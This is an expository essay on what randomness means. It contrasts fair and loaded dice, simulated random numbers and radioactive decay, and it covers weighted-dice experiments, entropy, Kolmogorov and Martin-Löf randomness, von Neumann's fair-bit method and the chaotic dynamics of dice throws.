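# Nondeterminism, bias and true randomness: loaded dice, simulated dice rolls, radioactive decay and free choice

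## What it means for an event to be determined, undetermined or random

Everyday speech, probability theory and physics all use the concept of randomness. People call events random when they seem haphazard, when nobody can foresee them, or when they happen by chance. The mathematics of randomness grew out of gambling. Christiaan Huygens published a treatise on reckoning in games of dice in 1657, and John Arbuthnot published an English translation in 1692. Until the early twentieth century, most scholars took chance to be a name for human ignorance, because the laws of nature seemed to determine every throw in advance. But in 1926 the physicist Max Born pointed out that quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each result when particles collide, and wrote that he was inclined to give up determinism for atoms. Albert Einstein wrote back that he was convinced God does not play dice. Philosophers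 have since distinguished several ideas that both men could have called "chance".

A fair die lands on each face about equally often in the long run, but a player cannot tell which face will come next. A loaded die favours one face, though the player still cannot be sure of the next throw. A computer's random-number function returns digits with no visible pattern, but it computes them by a fixed rule from a starting value, so the same starting value produces the same digits. A uranium atom may decay within the next minute or last billions of years, and on the standard account of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom now determines which.

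People call all four random, but for different reasons. They call the fair die random because its odds are balanced. The loaded die's odds are not, so anyone who calls it random must mean that the player is uncertain about the next throw. The computer function is called random because its digits look irregular, since a programmer who knows the starting value has no uncertainty about them. "Random" ordinarily means that the past did not determine the outcome only in the case of the uranium atom.

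The words do not help us choose between these meanings. Lüthy and Palmerino, in *Conceptual and Historical Reflections on Chance (and Related Concepts)*, trace "chance" to a Latin word for the way dice fall and "random" to an Old French word for rush and disorder. They conclude that such terms become clear only when one knows what the speaker means to exclude. Landsman (2019), in *Randomness?*, goes further, arguing that randomness always gets its meaning from an opposite, which changes with the use. Aristotle's man who goes to market for food and runs into his debtor meets him by chance because he did not go there for that purpose. Biologists call mutations random because they occur regardless of whether they help or harm the organism. They use the word this way whether or not the underlying chemistry is deterministic. Arbuthnot held that a die thrown with a given force and direction must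 land on a given side, and that he called the result chance only because he did not know the force and direction. He therefore took knowledge to be the opposite of chance, while Born took it to be determinism.

### Determined and undetermined events

Determinism has an exact definition based on the idea of a state. The complete state of a system at a given moment is everything about it at that moment that affects what it does next. In Newton's mechanics, the state of N particles consists of 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Positions alone are not enough, because two dice at the same point in the air, one spinning and one not, can land differently. Pierre-Simon Laplace mistakenly left out the momenta in 1814, when he imagined an intelligence that sees the whole future and past because it knows all the forces and positions in nature.

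Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, defines a theory as deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey its laws and agree at one time agree at all times. Likewise, if two smaller systems obey the same deterministic laws and are in the same complete state at noon, they are in the same state at every later moment. Chen's definition also implies that the present fixes the past, but for dice and decisions it only matters whether the present fixes the future. If each possible state is a point in an abstract space, a system's history is a curve through that space, and in a deterministic theory no two curves that the laws allow ever cross.

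A theory is indeterministic if two systems can share a complete state at one time and then develop differently under the same laws. An event is determined by an earlier state if it occurs in every history that passes through that state and obeys the laws. It is undetermined if it occurs in only some of those histories.

The definition compares possible histories, so a single throw cannot show whether its outcome was determined. A die that lands on four looks the same whether or not its earlier state also allowed a two. Whether an event is determined also depends on which earlier moment is considered. On the standard account, the state of a uranium atom at noon does not fix that it will decay at three, but the state just after the decay may well fix that a detector beside it clicks. Determinism is also a property of theories first. *Chance versus Randomness*, Antony Eagle's entry in the Stanford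 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts a system as deterministic only if the theory that describes it completely and correctly is deterministic. Newton's laws fix how a die falls, but this shows that a real die's fall is determined only insofar as those laws are the whole truth about it.

Philosophers dispute what "agree" means in the definition of determinism. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), in *Deterministic Theories*, imagine a world containing two exactly similar particles, and a second world in which the two have changed places. If these count as different, then two worlds could match in every respect up to now and later differ only in which particle is where, so determinism would fail over what looks like a matter of labels. They also discuss an example from the philosopher Gordon Belot, in which one set of equations serves two theories. Read as a theory of electromagnetism,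 the equations are deterministic, because certain mathematically different solutions describe the same physical situation. Read as a theory of the charges and velocities of invented point particles called "blips", they are indeterministic, because the same solutions now describe different situations. Belot concluded that determinism depends on how one interprets a theory and cannot be a formal property of it. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall reply that the rule for when two solutions count as the same is itself part of the mathematics, so Belot had described two theories. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means that nobody should call a theory deterministic before saying which differences are real. This problem does not arise for dice and atoms, because a three differs from a five, and a decayed atom from an intact one, whichever rule one uses.

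### Probability, chance and credence

An event is undetermined if more than one outcome was possible, however likely each was. Probabilities measure how likely outcomes are, from 0 (roughly, impossible) to 1 (certain). A distribution lists the possible outcomes with the probability of each. A fair die has a uniform distribution, in which every outcome has the same probability, here one sixth. A die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time has a biased, or skewed, distribution. A stochastic process is any process that people describe with a distribution, whether or not something underlying determines each outcome.

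Whether a distribution is uniform depends partly on how one divides the outcomes. A fair die has a uniform distribution over its six faces, but if the outcomes are grouped into "six" and "not six", the distribution favours "not six" five to one.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two kinds of probability in 1945. A credence is a person's degree of belief. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of one half in rain. A chance is a probability that belongs to the physical situation, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes among its examples of everyday probability claims that a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. If this probability is a chance, it was the same before anyone knew about radium.

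The philosopher David Lewis gave an example in which chance and credence differ. Someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start, the walker might have a 42 percent chance of reaching the centre by noon. After half an hour of bad turns the chance has fallen to 26 percent, and by 11:45, after some lucky ones, it has risen to 78 percent. The walker arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance of having got there by noon is 100 percent. A walker with no map might have a credence of one half all the way through. Similarly, once a coin has landed under someone's hand, the chance that it shows the side it landed on is 1, but an onlooker can still reasonably have a credence of one half in heads.

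The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* describes how Lewis's Principal Principle connects chance and credence. According to the principle, a reasonable person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else that bears on it, should have a credence equal to that chance. If a bent coin has a two-thirds chance of heads on its next toss, that person's credence in heads should be two thirds. In practice people learn chances by counting results, but the count is only evidence, because a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails. Philosophers disagree about whether a die can have a one-sixth chance of landing on a given face when the earlier state fixes how it falls, or whether onlookers only have a credence of one sixth.

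### The process and its record

Suppose a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, then gives a jumble of heads and tails in another hundred tosses. Most people would call the jumble random but hesitate to say the same of the run of heads. Yet each exact sequence had the same chance, one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Eagle concludes in *Probability and Randomness* that, since their chances are equal, the sequences must strike us differently because one is orderly and the other is not.

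He therefore separates a random process, which involves genuine chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly series of outcomes, however it arose. A coin placed heads up on a table shows the same outcome as a tossed coin that lands heads, but the placed coin did not land that way by chance, and nothing about a coin on the table shows whether it was placed or tossed. We can study whether a record of outcomes has a pattern without knowing where the record came from, which is useful because scientists often don't know the source of a new set of data. People judge patterns badly by eye, seeing them in disorderly data and missing them in orderly data, so mathematicians have developed stricter tests. One test is whether any description of the record is much shorter than the record itself.

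Ordinary research can also produce a random sample without using chance. A survey of incomes might take everyone whose minute of birth ends in a seven, which gives a good random sample if birth minutes have nothing to do with income.

People ordinarily treat chance and randomness as the same thing. Eagle calls this view the Commonplace Thesis, which says that something is random if and only if it happens by chance. Many people feel that a truly random event has no explanation. If they are right and every chance event is random, probabilities can never explain anything, which would be a problem for much of science. If everything random must involve chance, the survey above is not a random sample. Because chance belongs to single outcomes and disorder to whole records, Eagle first revises the thesis to say that an outcome happens by chance if and only if enough repetitions of the same trial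 under the same conditions would give a patternless record that includes it. The revised thesis still fails in both directions, since a biased coin can produce its tosses by chance and leave a lopsided record, while a fully determined process can leave a patternless one. Eagle concludes that a patternless record is a reason to suspect chance, though other evidence can override it.

Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, also defended a different proposal, that "random" means unpredictable. He argued that chance and disorder are each too narrow to cover what the sciences call random. Geneticists, for example, call mating random when pairs form without regard to genetic traits, and they do not mean that the pairing lacks a cause. Landsman thinks it is a mistake to look for a single meaning. Whoever is right, predictability is a separate question, because it depends on who is predicting.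 A programmer who knows the starting value of a random-number function can predict every digit it will return, but someone who sees only the digits cannot, even though the machine is the same.

### The questions to put to each example

Someone who calls an event random may be answering any of the following.

- Did the complete earlier state, together with the laws, fix the outcome?
- Does the outcome have a probability?
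- If the possible outcomes have probabilities, are these equal?
- Could anyone predict the outcome, and from what information?
- Is the record of many such outcomes free of pattern?

The outcomes of an undetermined event need not be equally probable, and a record of such events need not be a jumble. Eagle gives the example of rolling two fair dice repeatedly, writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Suppose for the sake of argument that dice rolls are undetermined, so that the earlier state does not fix what comes next. A 1 still has a probability of 1/36 and a 0 a probability of 35/36, so the record is quite orderly, with nearly all 0s and a few scattered 1s.

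A process that records 1 for a double six and 0 for any other roll is highly predictable in one sense, because a gambler who always bets on 0 wins about 97 times in 100. But nobody can tell beforehand which roll will give a 1, and the best credence anyone can have in a double six on a particular roll is 1/36. A computer function that simulates the dice from a fixed starting value can produce a record with the same long stretches of 0s and rare 1s. A gambler who does not know the starting value will do no better with the simulation than with the dice, although the starting value and the rule fixed every entry in advance.

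## Loaded dice: random outcomes with unequal odds

A double six is rare even when both dice are fair. A loaded die has unequal odds by itself because a weight hidden inside it, near one face, makes it come to rest on that face more than one time in six.

The weight works by shifting the die's centre of mass, the point about which it balances. When the heavy side is down, the centre of mass is low and the die has less gravitational energy than when the heavy side is up. At the start of a throw this hardly matters, because a die leaving the hand has much more energy than the difference between its resting positions, and it can tip over any edge. Bounces and friction then drain the energy away. Towards the end, the die may have enough left to topple off a face that holds the heavy side up, but too little to climb back. So the weight increases the share of throws that end heavy side down, while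 some throws still end on every other face. Two throws of the same loaded die can come out differently because they begin differently, and the weight does nothing to make them begin alike. (Whether anyone could calculate a single throw from its beginning is a separate question, and it arises for fair dice too.)

### Half a million rolls of weighted dice

The largest measurement of loaded dice comes from Kinney, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Dissipation Modulates Sensitivity to Corner Advantage in Weighted Dice*. They printed plastic cubes in which each of the eight corners was either weighted or not. This gives 256 patterns, but only 23 remain when patterns that match after turning the cube are counted once. They made three copies of each. A motor tipped the dice, six at a time, down a cardboard seesaw with obstacles and a felt landing zone, and a camera read the upper faces. The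 machine recorded 515,754 rolls. The cubes with no weighted corners and those with all eight weighted served as a check, because their centres of mass lie in the middle. These landed on all faces about equally often, and no roll seemed to influence the next.

For each face a die can rest on, Kinney and colleagues count the weighted corners on that face and subtract the weighted corners on the face opposite. They call the result the corner advantage, written Δ. The probability of coming to rest on a face then follows this formula closely:

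P(face) = e<sup>βΔ</sup> ÷ (the sum of e<sup>βΔ</sup> over all six faces)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and β measures how strongly the die responds to its weights. If β were 0, every face would have probability one sixth. Dividing by the sum makes the six probabilities add up to 1. Physicists use a formula of the same form, the Boltzmann distribution, to calculate how often gas molecules occupy states of different energy. In 1983, E. M. Levin tossed seven brass-weighted cubes at least 600 times each and found that this distribution roughly fits loaded dice.

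If a die has two weighted corners at the ends of one edge, the two faces that meet at that edge each hold both weights, so the advantage of resting on either is 2. The two opposite faces hold no weights and have an advantage of −2. The other two faces hold one weight each and have an advantage of 0. The measured β for dice with two weighted corners was about 0.300, so the terms in the sum are e<sup>0.6</sup> = 1.822, e<sup>0</sup> = 1 and e<sup>−0.6</sup> = 0.549. Each occurs twice, so the sum is 6.742. Dividing a term by the sum gives the odds of the corresponding face.

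If instead six corners are weighted and the two empty ones lie at the ends of an edge, the advantages are again 2, 0 and −2. But the measured β for dice with six weighted corners was only 0.163.

| The die rests on | Corner advantage | Two weighted corners | Six weighted corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two heaviest faces | 2 | 0.270 | 0.223 |
| Each of the two middle faces | 0 | 0.148 | 0.161 |
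| Each of the two lightest faces | −2 | 0.081 | 0.116 |

With two weights, the die rests on a given heavy face more than three times as often as on a given light one, but it still ends on that light face about once in twelve rolls. The middle faces come up less often than one time in six, even though their weights balance. No extra force is needed to explain this, because the heavy faces gain more probability than the light faces lose, and the total must be 1, so the middle faces lose the difference. In Kinney and colleagues' rolls, a balanced face came up less often the more unequal the other four faces were.

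The fall in β from 0.300 to 0.163 means that extra weight made the dice less responsive to where the weight was. Kinney and colleagues attribute this to how fast a die loses energy. They filmed 116 rolls each of the empty cube and the cube with all eight corners weighted. Both changed faces about the same number of times, but the weighted cube usually settled in half a second to a second, while the empty one often took up to a second and a half. The team also wrote a simple model in which a die hops between six states while its energy decays. If the energy decays quickly, the die gets stuck wherever it is and the odds stay nearly even, whereas slower decay gives it time to reach the favoured faces.

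There may also be a simpler reason. One extra weight on the lower face changes the energy by the same amount in any of these dice, but a heavier die lands with more energy because all of them fall from the same height. If β depends on the ratio of these two energies, it should be inversely proportional to the die's total mass. In their simulations, Kinney and colleagues gave the cube a mass of 4 grams and each weight 1 gram, so a die with two weights has a mass of 6 grams and a die with six weights has a mass of 10 grams. If the real dice had similar proportions, β would drop from 0.300 to 0.18, which is most of the way to 0.163.

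The simulations used MuJoCo, a program that computes the motion of rigid bodies, to run 138,000 rolls on a ramp with pegs. They reproduced the exponential formula and the decline in β with added weight. But simulated dice with more weights went through more faces before settling, and the films did not show this. The simulated and real results also differed for a 24th die, which had equal weights at the centres of two opposite faces. Its centre of mass was in the middle, so any bias had to come from how its mass was spread around the axes of rotation. In 21,925 real rolls it landed on the weighted faces slightly less often than the others, while in simulation it landed on them more often. The bias in the real rolls was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and the simulated bias was in the opposite direction, so this is weak evidence that anything besides the centre of mass matters much.

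### Odds from shape alone

Shape alone can bias a die, without any added weight. Sheep's knucklebones, long used as dice, do not land on all sides equally often. In *Putting Rigid Bodies to Rest*, Baktash, Sharp and colleagues (2025) calculate such odds without simulating throws. They assume that the object starts in a random orientation and has negligible momentum, as if it were rolling through a thick liquid. It touches the floor at one point, topples in the direction that lowers its centre of mass, and stops on the first face from which it cannot topple further. Each starting orientation leads to one resting face, so the probability of a face is the share of orientations that lead to it.

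A cube that can rest on all its faces will settle on the face directly below its centre of mass. The probability of each face is therefore the fraction of all directions from the centre of mass that pass through it. A weight that moves the centre of mass closer to one face makes that face cover more directions, so it becomes more likely. Other shapes need the full calculation, because a leaning block may be unable to stand on one of its sides, however many directions that side covers.

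For the die with two weights at the ends of one edge, with the masses from the simulations, the rule gives probabilities of about 0.234 for each heavy face, 0.153 for each middle one and 0.113 for each light one. So a die that loses its energy at once is still biased, though less than the dice on the seesaw. This conflicts with the six-state model of Kinney and colleagues, in which instant loss of energy makes all faces equally likely because the die starts on a face chosen with equal probability from the six and stays there. A real die starts at some angle to the floor and has to fall onto one of its faces.

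The effect of a soft surface is unclear. *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions* (2013) describes a U-shaped die that followed the same exponential formula, with the height of the centre of mass in place of the count of corners. The experimenters tossed it 1,950 times onto a hard surface and dropped it 150 times onto a wool carpet. The odds were more unequal on the carpet, which tended to tip the die out of positions with a high centre of mass. Carpet absorbs energy, so by Kinney and colleagues' explanation for their heavy dice, the odds should have been more equal. The result does not refute that explanation, because the die, the way of throwing and the number of throws were all different, but it is a reason to take seriously their warning that the values of β are specific to their apparatus.

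Baktash and colleagues also run the calculation backwards, choosing the odds first and then letting a program deform a shape until it has them. They designed a die with the odds of two, three or more coin tosses, and figures of a kitten and an armadillo that each rest in three positions with equal probability. They printed some of their designs and rolled them by hand, some several hundred times and one about a thousand. The results agreed fairly well with the calculation, though less well for dice with a very improbable face, whose momentum can carry them past their predicted resting place.

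One of their dice has eleven faces, numbered 2 to 12, with the same odds as the sum of two ordinary dice, such as 1/36 for a 2 and 6/36 for a 7. Nobody thinks the sum of two fair dice is less a matter of luck than either die alone, so unequal odds alone cannot make an outcome less a matter of luck. Shape, however, can remove luck altogether. In 2006 Péter Várkonyi and Gábor Domokos described the Gömböc, a body of uniform material with only one stable resting position. It rolls back to that position however one puts it down, so that outcome has probability 1.

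### Weldon's dice

Even ordinary dice have a slight bias, but detecting it takes an enormous number of throws. In 1894 the English biologist Raphael Weldon wrote to Francis Galton about the results of throwing twelve dice 26,306 times. According to Dimitriadis, Tzouka and Koutsoyiannis in *Windows of predictability in dice motion*, fives and sixes made up 0.3377 of the results, where fair dice would give 0.3333. In 315,672 results, that is nearly 1,400 more than expected, over five times the typical fluctuation for fair dice. Fair dice would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a million such experiments.

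The statistician Karl Pearson thought the dice themselves were responsible. *Chi-Square test of GOF* (2022), a set of lecture slides, explains that makers of cheap dice hollow out the spots, so the face with six holes is lighter than the opposite face, which has one, and tends to end up on top. The same goes for the five, which lies opposite the two. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warned students who wanted to try such experiments that cheap dice are often badly shaped and that deep marks can upset their balance.

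In 2009 Zacariah Labby repeated Weldon's experiment with a machine, again throwing twelve dice 26,306 times. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the results were close to those of fair dice, and earlier throws had no influence on later ones. Labby used different dice and threw them differently, so his results do not show that Weldon's result was a mistake.

Weldon's dice were slightly loaded, but they were fair for ordinary purposes, and no gambler would have noticed the bias. At the odds for a fair die, a bet on five or six would have returned an average profit of about 1.3 percent of the stake. The excess of fives and sixes would have reached twice the typical random fluctuation only after about 47,000 rolls of a single die.

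### How much uncertainty a loaded die leaves

Bias makes outcomes easier to guess, and in 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon introduced entropy to measure by how much. An outcome with probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits of surprise: 1 bit if p is 1/2, 2 bits if p is 1/4, and none if the outcome is certain. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

A fair die has six outcomes that each carry log<sub>2</sub> 6 = 2.585 bits, so its entropy is 2.585 bits. For the die with two weights, a heavy face carries 1.89 bits, a middle one 2.75 and a light one 3.62. The average is

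2 × (0.270 × 1.89 + 0.148 × 2.75 + 0.081 × 3.62) ≈ 2.43 bits.

The load therefore removes only about 6 percent of the uncertainty, even though it makes some faces more than three times as likely as others.

When someone gets only one guess, the relevant measure is min-entropy, the surprise of the most likely outcome. The best guess about the loaded die is a heavy face, which is right 27 percent of the time, against 17 percent for any guess about a fair die. The loaded die's min-entropy is therefore −log<sub>2</sub> 0.270 = 1.89 bits. For a fair die, min-entropy equals the entropy, 2.585 bits. In any biased distribution it is lower than the entropy, sometimes far lower. If a person picks the same password half the time and otherwise picks evenly from 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) others, the entropy is 11 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit, because a thief who tries the favourite password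 gets in half the time.

Coins show what happens under heavy bias:

| Probability of heads | Entropy (bits per toss) | Min-entropy (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 |

Entropy falls towards zero as the bias grows, but reaches zero only when one outcome is certain. It depends only on the probabilities. For anyone who knows only the odds, a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has the same entropy as a quantum measurement with outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even if earlier conditions determine every toss of the coin.

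### Whether a biased record is random

Suppose someone tosses a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads a thousand times and gets 900 heads and 100 tails, with the tails scattered in no apparent order. This record is not random under the best-known mathematical definition of a random sequence.

The definition goes back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It treats the record as a string of 0s and 1s. A description of the record is another such string, from which a fixed computer program can rebuild it. A string of a thousand alternating 1s and 0s has a very short description, but a random string has none much shorter than itself. Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of a thousand digits, but fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> strings of 989 digits or fewer to describe them, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by even 11 digits.

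Kolmogorov proved that some programs do as well as any other on every string, apart from a fixed number of extra digits that becomes negligible when the strings are long. The choice among these programs therefore matters little for long strings, even though a program could have any given string built into it. But no procedure can work out the length of the shortest description in every case. Finding a short description shows that a record is not random, but failing to find one does not prove that it is random.

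An easy way to shorten the record of a biased coin's tosses is to group them in pairs and write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. If the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, two heads come up in 81 percent of pairs and take one digit instead of two. The average is 1.29 digits a pair, or about 645 digits for a thousand tosses.

A better way is to imagine a list, in alphabetical order, of all sequences of a thousand tosses with exactly 100 tails. There are about 2<sup>464</sup> of them. The record can then be described by its number of tails, which takes ten binary digits, and its place in the list, which takes about 465. The total is 475 digits instead of a thousand, close to the 469 calculated from the entropy. In general, a long record of independent outcomes can be shortened to roughly its length times the entropy of each outcome,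 and rarely to much less.

By this standard, most chance processes produce records that are not quite random, though some come very close. Recording a thousand rolls of the die with two weights takes about 2,426 binary digits, compared with 2,585 for a fair die. For Weldon's dice, if fives and sixes shared the excess equally, using the bias would save about 20 digits out of 816,000, and describing the bias would use up some of those.

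#### Random relative to the odds

The tosses of a biased coin seem random because nobody can predict which will land tails. The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises had offered a definition of randomness that allows for bias. He compared throws of dice with milestones along a road, where large stones stand at regular intervals among small ones. If every tenth stone is large, nine in ten are small, the same proportion as heads from the 0.9 coin. A traveller who bets on a large stone after nine small ones in a row will always win, but waiting for nine heads in a row gives a gambler no advantage with the coin. Von Mises called a sequence random if no such rule for choosing when to bet could pick out outcomes in different proportions from the whole sequence. The proportions in the whole sequence could be half and half or nine to one.

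Von Mises did not specify which rules count. Without a restriction no sequence would pass, because for any sequence some rule exists in the abstract that happens to pick out all its heads. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing only rules that a computer could follow. But Jean Ville had shown the year before that some sequences survive all these rules and have the right proportions in the long run, yet never have fewer heads than tails at any point. With a fair coin, heads should fall behind tails and catch up again endlessly.

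In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf replaced the separate requirements with a single one, that a random infinite sequence must pass every statistical test a computer could carry out. For fair coins, a quite different definition turned out to give exactly the same sequences. It requires every opening stretch to be nearly incompressible, provided that each compressed description marks its own end, as a telephone number does.

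Martin-Löf's definition also works for a biased coin. A sequence is random for a 0.9 coin if it passes all the tests that such a coin would be expected to pass. In terms of compression, a record counts as random for the coin if no description of it is much shorter, in binary digits, than minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. For the record with 900 heads and 100 tails, that number is 469, and the best descriptions are about that long, so the record counts as random for this coin. A jumbled record of 500 heads and 500 tails has a probability of about 2<sup>−1737</sup> from the same coin, but copying it out takes only a thousand digits, so it does not count as random. A thousand heads in a row have a probability of about 2<sup>−152</sup> but a much shorter description, so they fail too.

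#### The objection that anything can be random

The philosopher John Earman concluded that disorder and randomness are separate concepts. Disorder depends only on the record of outcomes and "takes the sequence at face value, caring nothing for genesis". Randomness, in his sense, depends on whether the record reflects the probabilities of the process that produced it. If a coin lands on one side with probability 0.9, a typical record of its tosses is therefore random but only partly disordered, while a patternless record from the same coin with equal numbers of heads and tails is disordered but not random.

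Eagle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that randomness can be defined relative to the odds, but he objects to using that definition to infer from a record that chance produced it. If "random" means random relative to some odds, the inference is worthless, because every record meets that condition. An endless run of heads, for example, is random relative to the odds of a two-headed coin. If it means random relative to the actual chances, we have to know those chances before we can say whether the record fits them, and then there is nothing left to infer. Disorder in Kolmogorov's sense can be applied without knowing the chances, and Eagle thinks the word "random" suits it better.

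He is right that the inference fails if any odds are allowed, including odds that change from toss to toss. But the claim that a record came from independent tosses with the same odds each time can still be tested. For example, if a record alternates strictly between heads and tails, only a fair coin would give its long-run proportion of half heads. The record fails the tests for a fair coin, so it fits no coin of this kind. In general, the proportions in a record show which odds to test, and the rest of the record can then pass or fail. Someone needs to assume beforehand only that the tosses were independent and had the same odds. That is a substantive assumption, and records can be evidence against it, but it requires much less than knowing the chances.

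Denying that biased processes involve chance does not save the link between chance and disorder either. Eagle points out that hardly anything but a fair coin would then involve chance, unless one could break unequal odds down into equally likely cases, as Laplace did. That works for the sum of two dice, where six of the thirty-six equally likely rolls give a 7, but the loaded die with probabilities of 0.270, 0.148 and 0.081 has no equally likely cases to count.

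The word "random" sounds wrong when the odds are extreme. For example, it is odd to call a good fielder's catch of an easy ball random, even if there was a small but real chance of a drop. Eagle suggests reserving the word for outcomes that are purely a matter of chance, meaning that the laws of probability alone explain them. The fielder's skill also helps explain the catch, whereas a 1 on the loaded die has no better explanation than its odds.

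### Fair bits from a biased coin

A biased coin can stand in for a fair one, which suggests that its randomness is not of a weaker kind. The mathematician John von Neumann published a simple way to do this in 1951. You toss the coin twice, writing 1 if it lands heads then tails and 0 if it lands tails then heads. If both tosses agree, you write nothing and start again.

The method works because the two orders are equally probable. With the 0.9 coin, heads then tails has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and tails then heads has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each output is therefore equally likely to be 1 or 0, and is independent of the others. Nobody needs to know the bias, because it affects both orders equally.

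The method discards most tosses. With the 0.9 coin, only 18 pairs in a hundred give a fair bit, so each bit takes about eleven tosses on average. With the 0.99 coin, it takes about a hundred. The 0.9 coin's entropy allows up to 0.469 fair bits per toss, but the method gets only 0.09.

One can recover most of the difference with the list of sequences used to compress the record. All sequences of a thousand tosses with exactly 100 tails have the same probability, 0.9<sup>900</sup> × 0.1<sup>100</sup>. The observed sequence is therefore equally likely to be at any of about 2<sup>464</sup> positions in the list, which is enough for about 460 fair bits. The same holds for any other number of tails, though the lists have different lengths. No method can extract more fair bits on average than the entropy of the tosses. A biased coin therefore provides the same kind of uncertainty as a fair coin,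 but less of it per toss.

### Outcomes that depend on each other

All of this assumes that earlier tosses do not affect later ones, but in many chance processes they do. If someone draws balls from an urn without putting them back, every red ball taken makes the next draw less likely to be red. In a Markov chain, the probability of each outcome depends on the previous outcome, and once that is known, earlier ones make no difference. Eagle's example is the weather. A sunny day is more likely after a sunny day than after a rainy one, and one could model this as a Markov chain in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's.

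A coin that repeats its last result nine times in ten, whichever side that was, gives half heads and half tails in the long run, so a count of the results would suggest a fair coin. But two heads in a row make up 45 percent of all pairs of consecutive tosses, compared with 25 percent for a fair coin. If each result is recorded as "same" or "different", the record is like that of a 0.9 coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, independently of earlier tosses. The repeating coin's entropy is therefore 0.469 bits a toss, and a thousand tosses can be compressed to about 470 binary digits. A gambler who always bets on the last result will win nine times in ten. Under von Mises's definition, the 0.9 coin is therefore random but the repeating coin is not, although each of its results could also have been different.

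Von Neumann's method also breaks down on the repeating coin. Heads then tails is still as common as tails then heads, so the 1s and 0s come out even. But a pair that ends in tails makes it likely that the next pair begins with tails. As a result, each digit differs from the one before it 64 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected of fair bits. Counting the 1s and 0s would not reveal this fault, because it appears only in how successive results are related. This is why Kinney and colleagues tested their control dice for any link between one roll and the next. They also threw out readings from dice that had stuck in the landing zone, since the camera would otherwise have recorded the same face repeatedly as if each reading were a new roll.

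## Dice, coins, roulette and computer generators: determined processes that look random

Newton's laws are enough to work out how a thrown die moves. Twelve numbers describe the start of a throw: three for the position of the die's centre, three for its orientation, three for its velocity and three for its spin. Someone who knows these numbers, the die's shape and weight, and the friction and springiness of the table can calculate the die's path through the air and every bounce until it lies still, and the same start always gives the same face.

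Physicists group all the starts that end with the die resting on a given face into that face's basin of attraction, like the area of land that drains into one river. A cube has six basins, which together cover every possible throw except those that leave the die balanced on an edge or a corner. These exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible throws. Rough knowledge of a throw would be enough to predict the face if the basins were six large blocks, but if they are thin layers folded into one another, a small error puts the throw in the wrong basin.

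### How predictable a die is

Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues at the Technical University of Lodz in Poland simulated throws of balanced, sharp-edged dice of several regular shapes, including the cube, in *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?* (2011). They call a throw predictable if almost every starting condition has a region around it, perhaps very small, in which all starting conditions lead to the same face. Dice throws are predictable in this sense, so a machine that could repeat a throw to within that region would get the same face every time.

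They call a throw "fair by dynamics" if the starts near any given start lead to all the faces in equal shares, however small the range of starts considered. A throw cannot be both predictable and fair by dynamics, because a predictable throw has a region of starts that all lead to the same face, which fairness by dynamics rules out. So the team's conclusion that dice are not fair by dynamics does not imply that any face comes up more than one time in six in ordinary play.

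The simulations also showed a bias that could matter to players. The face that is lowest at the start of the throw is more likely than any other to be lowest when the die stops. On a cube, the number that starts on top is therefore slightly more likely than the others to end on top, as Inside Science's *Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (2012) reported of the Lodz work. The bias shrinks as the die spins and bounces more, but it would vanish only at energies that a hand or a cup cannot supply. The physicists also filmed real dice at 1,500 frames a second and found that the dice often kept the same face through a bounce, which helps explain how the starting position can still affect the result.

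Counting how often each face comes up will not reveal this bias if the die starts in a different position each time, because each face is then favored in some rolls. The rolls of weighted dice on a cardboard seesaw offer a better check. Each die presumably began a roll on the face where the previous roll had left it, so the bias should have made each result depend on the one before. Kinney and colleagues found no such dependence in their balanced dice, so a ramp with obstacles may tumble a die enough to make the starting face irrelevant.

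Dice are hard to predict mainly because they bounce. A difference of a fraction of a degree in the die's angle when it meets the table can change which corner hits first, and so change how the die spins afterward. Suppose each bounce multiplies an error tenfold. To predict the die's orientation to within ten degrees after six bounces, one would need to know its starting orientation to within a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Each further bounce would require one more decimal place. But the die loses energy at every impact and stops after a few bounces, so a finite number of decimal places is always enough.

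In *Randomness of the tossed coin*, Kapitaniak (2012) makes the same point about basins. Their boundaries are smooth after any finite number of bounces, so for any start that does not lie on a boundary, a small enough error does not change the outcome. Only an endless series of bounces would make the boundaries fractal, with new folds at every magnification, and then no accuracy would be enough. With smooth boundaries, halving the error in the start halves the share of throws whose outcome is in doubt. With fractal boundaries, that share is proportional to the error raised to a power smaller than 1. If the power were 0.1, halving the error would settle only about 7 percent of the doubtful throws.

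The energy lost in each bounce, as well as the number of bounces, affects how predictable a die roll is. Nagler (2008), in *How random is dice tossing?*, modeled the die as a barbell, two marked weights at the ends of a rod, which can come to rest in only two ways. How unpredictable the result is depends on the barbell's starting conditions and on how much energy the bounces absorb. Nagler calls the barbell pseudorandom even when its results look random, because the laws of physics determine each one.

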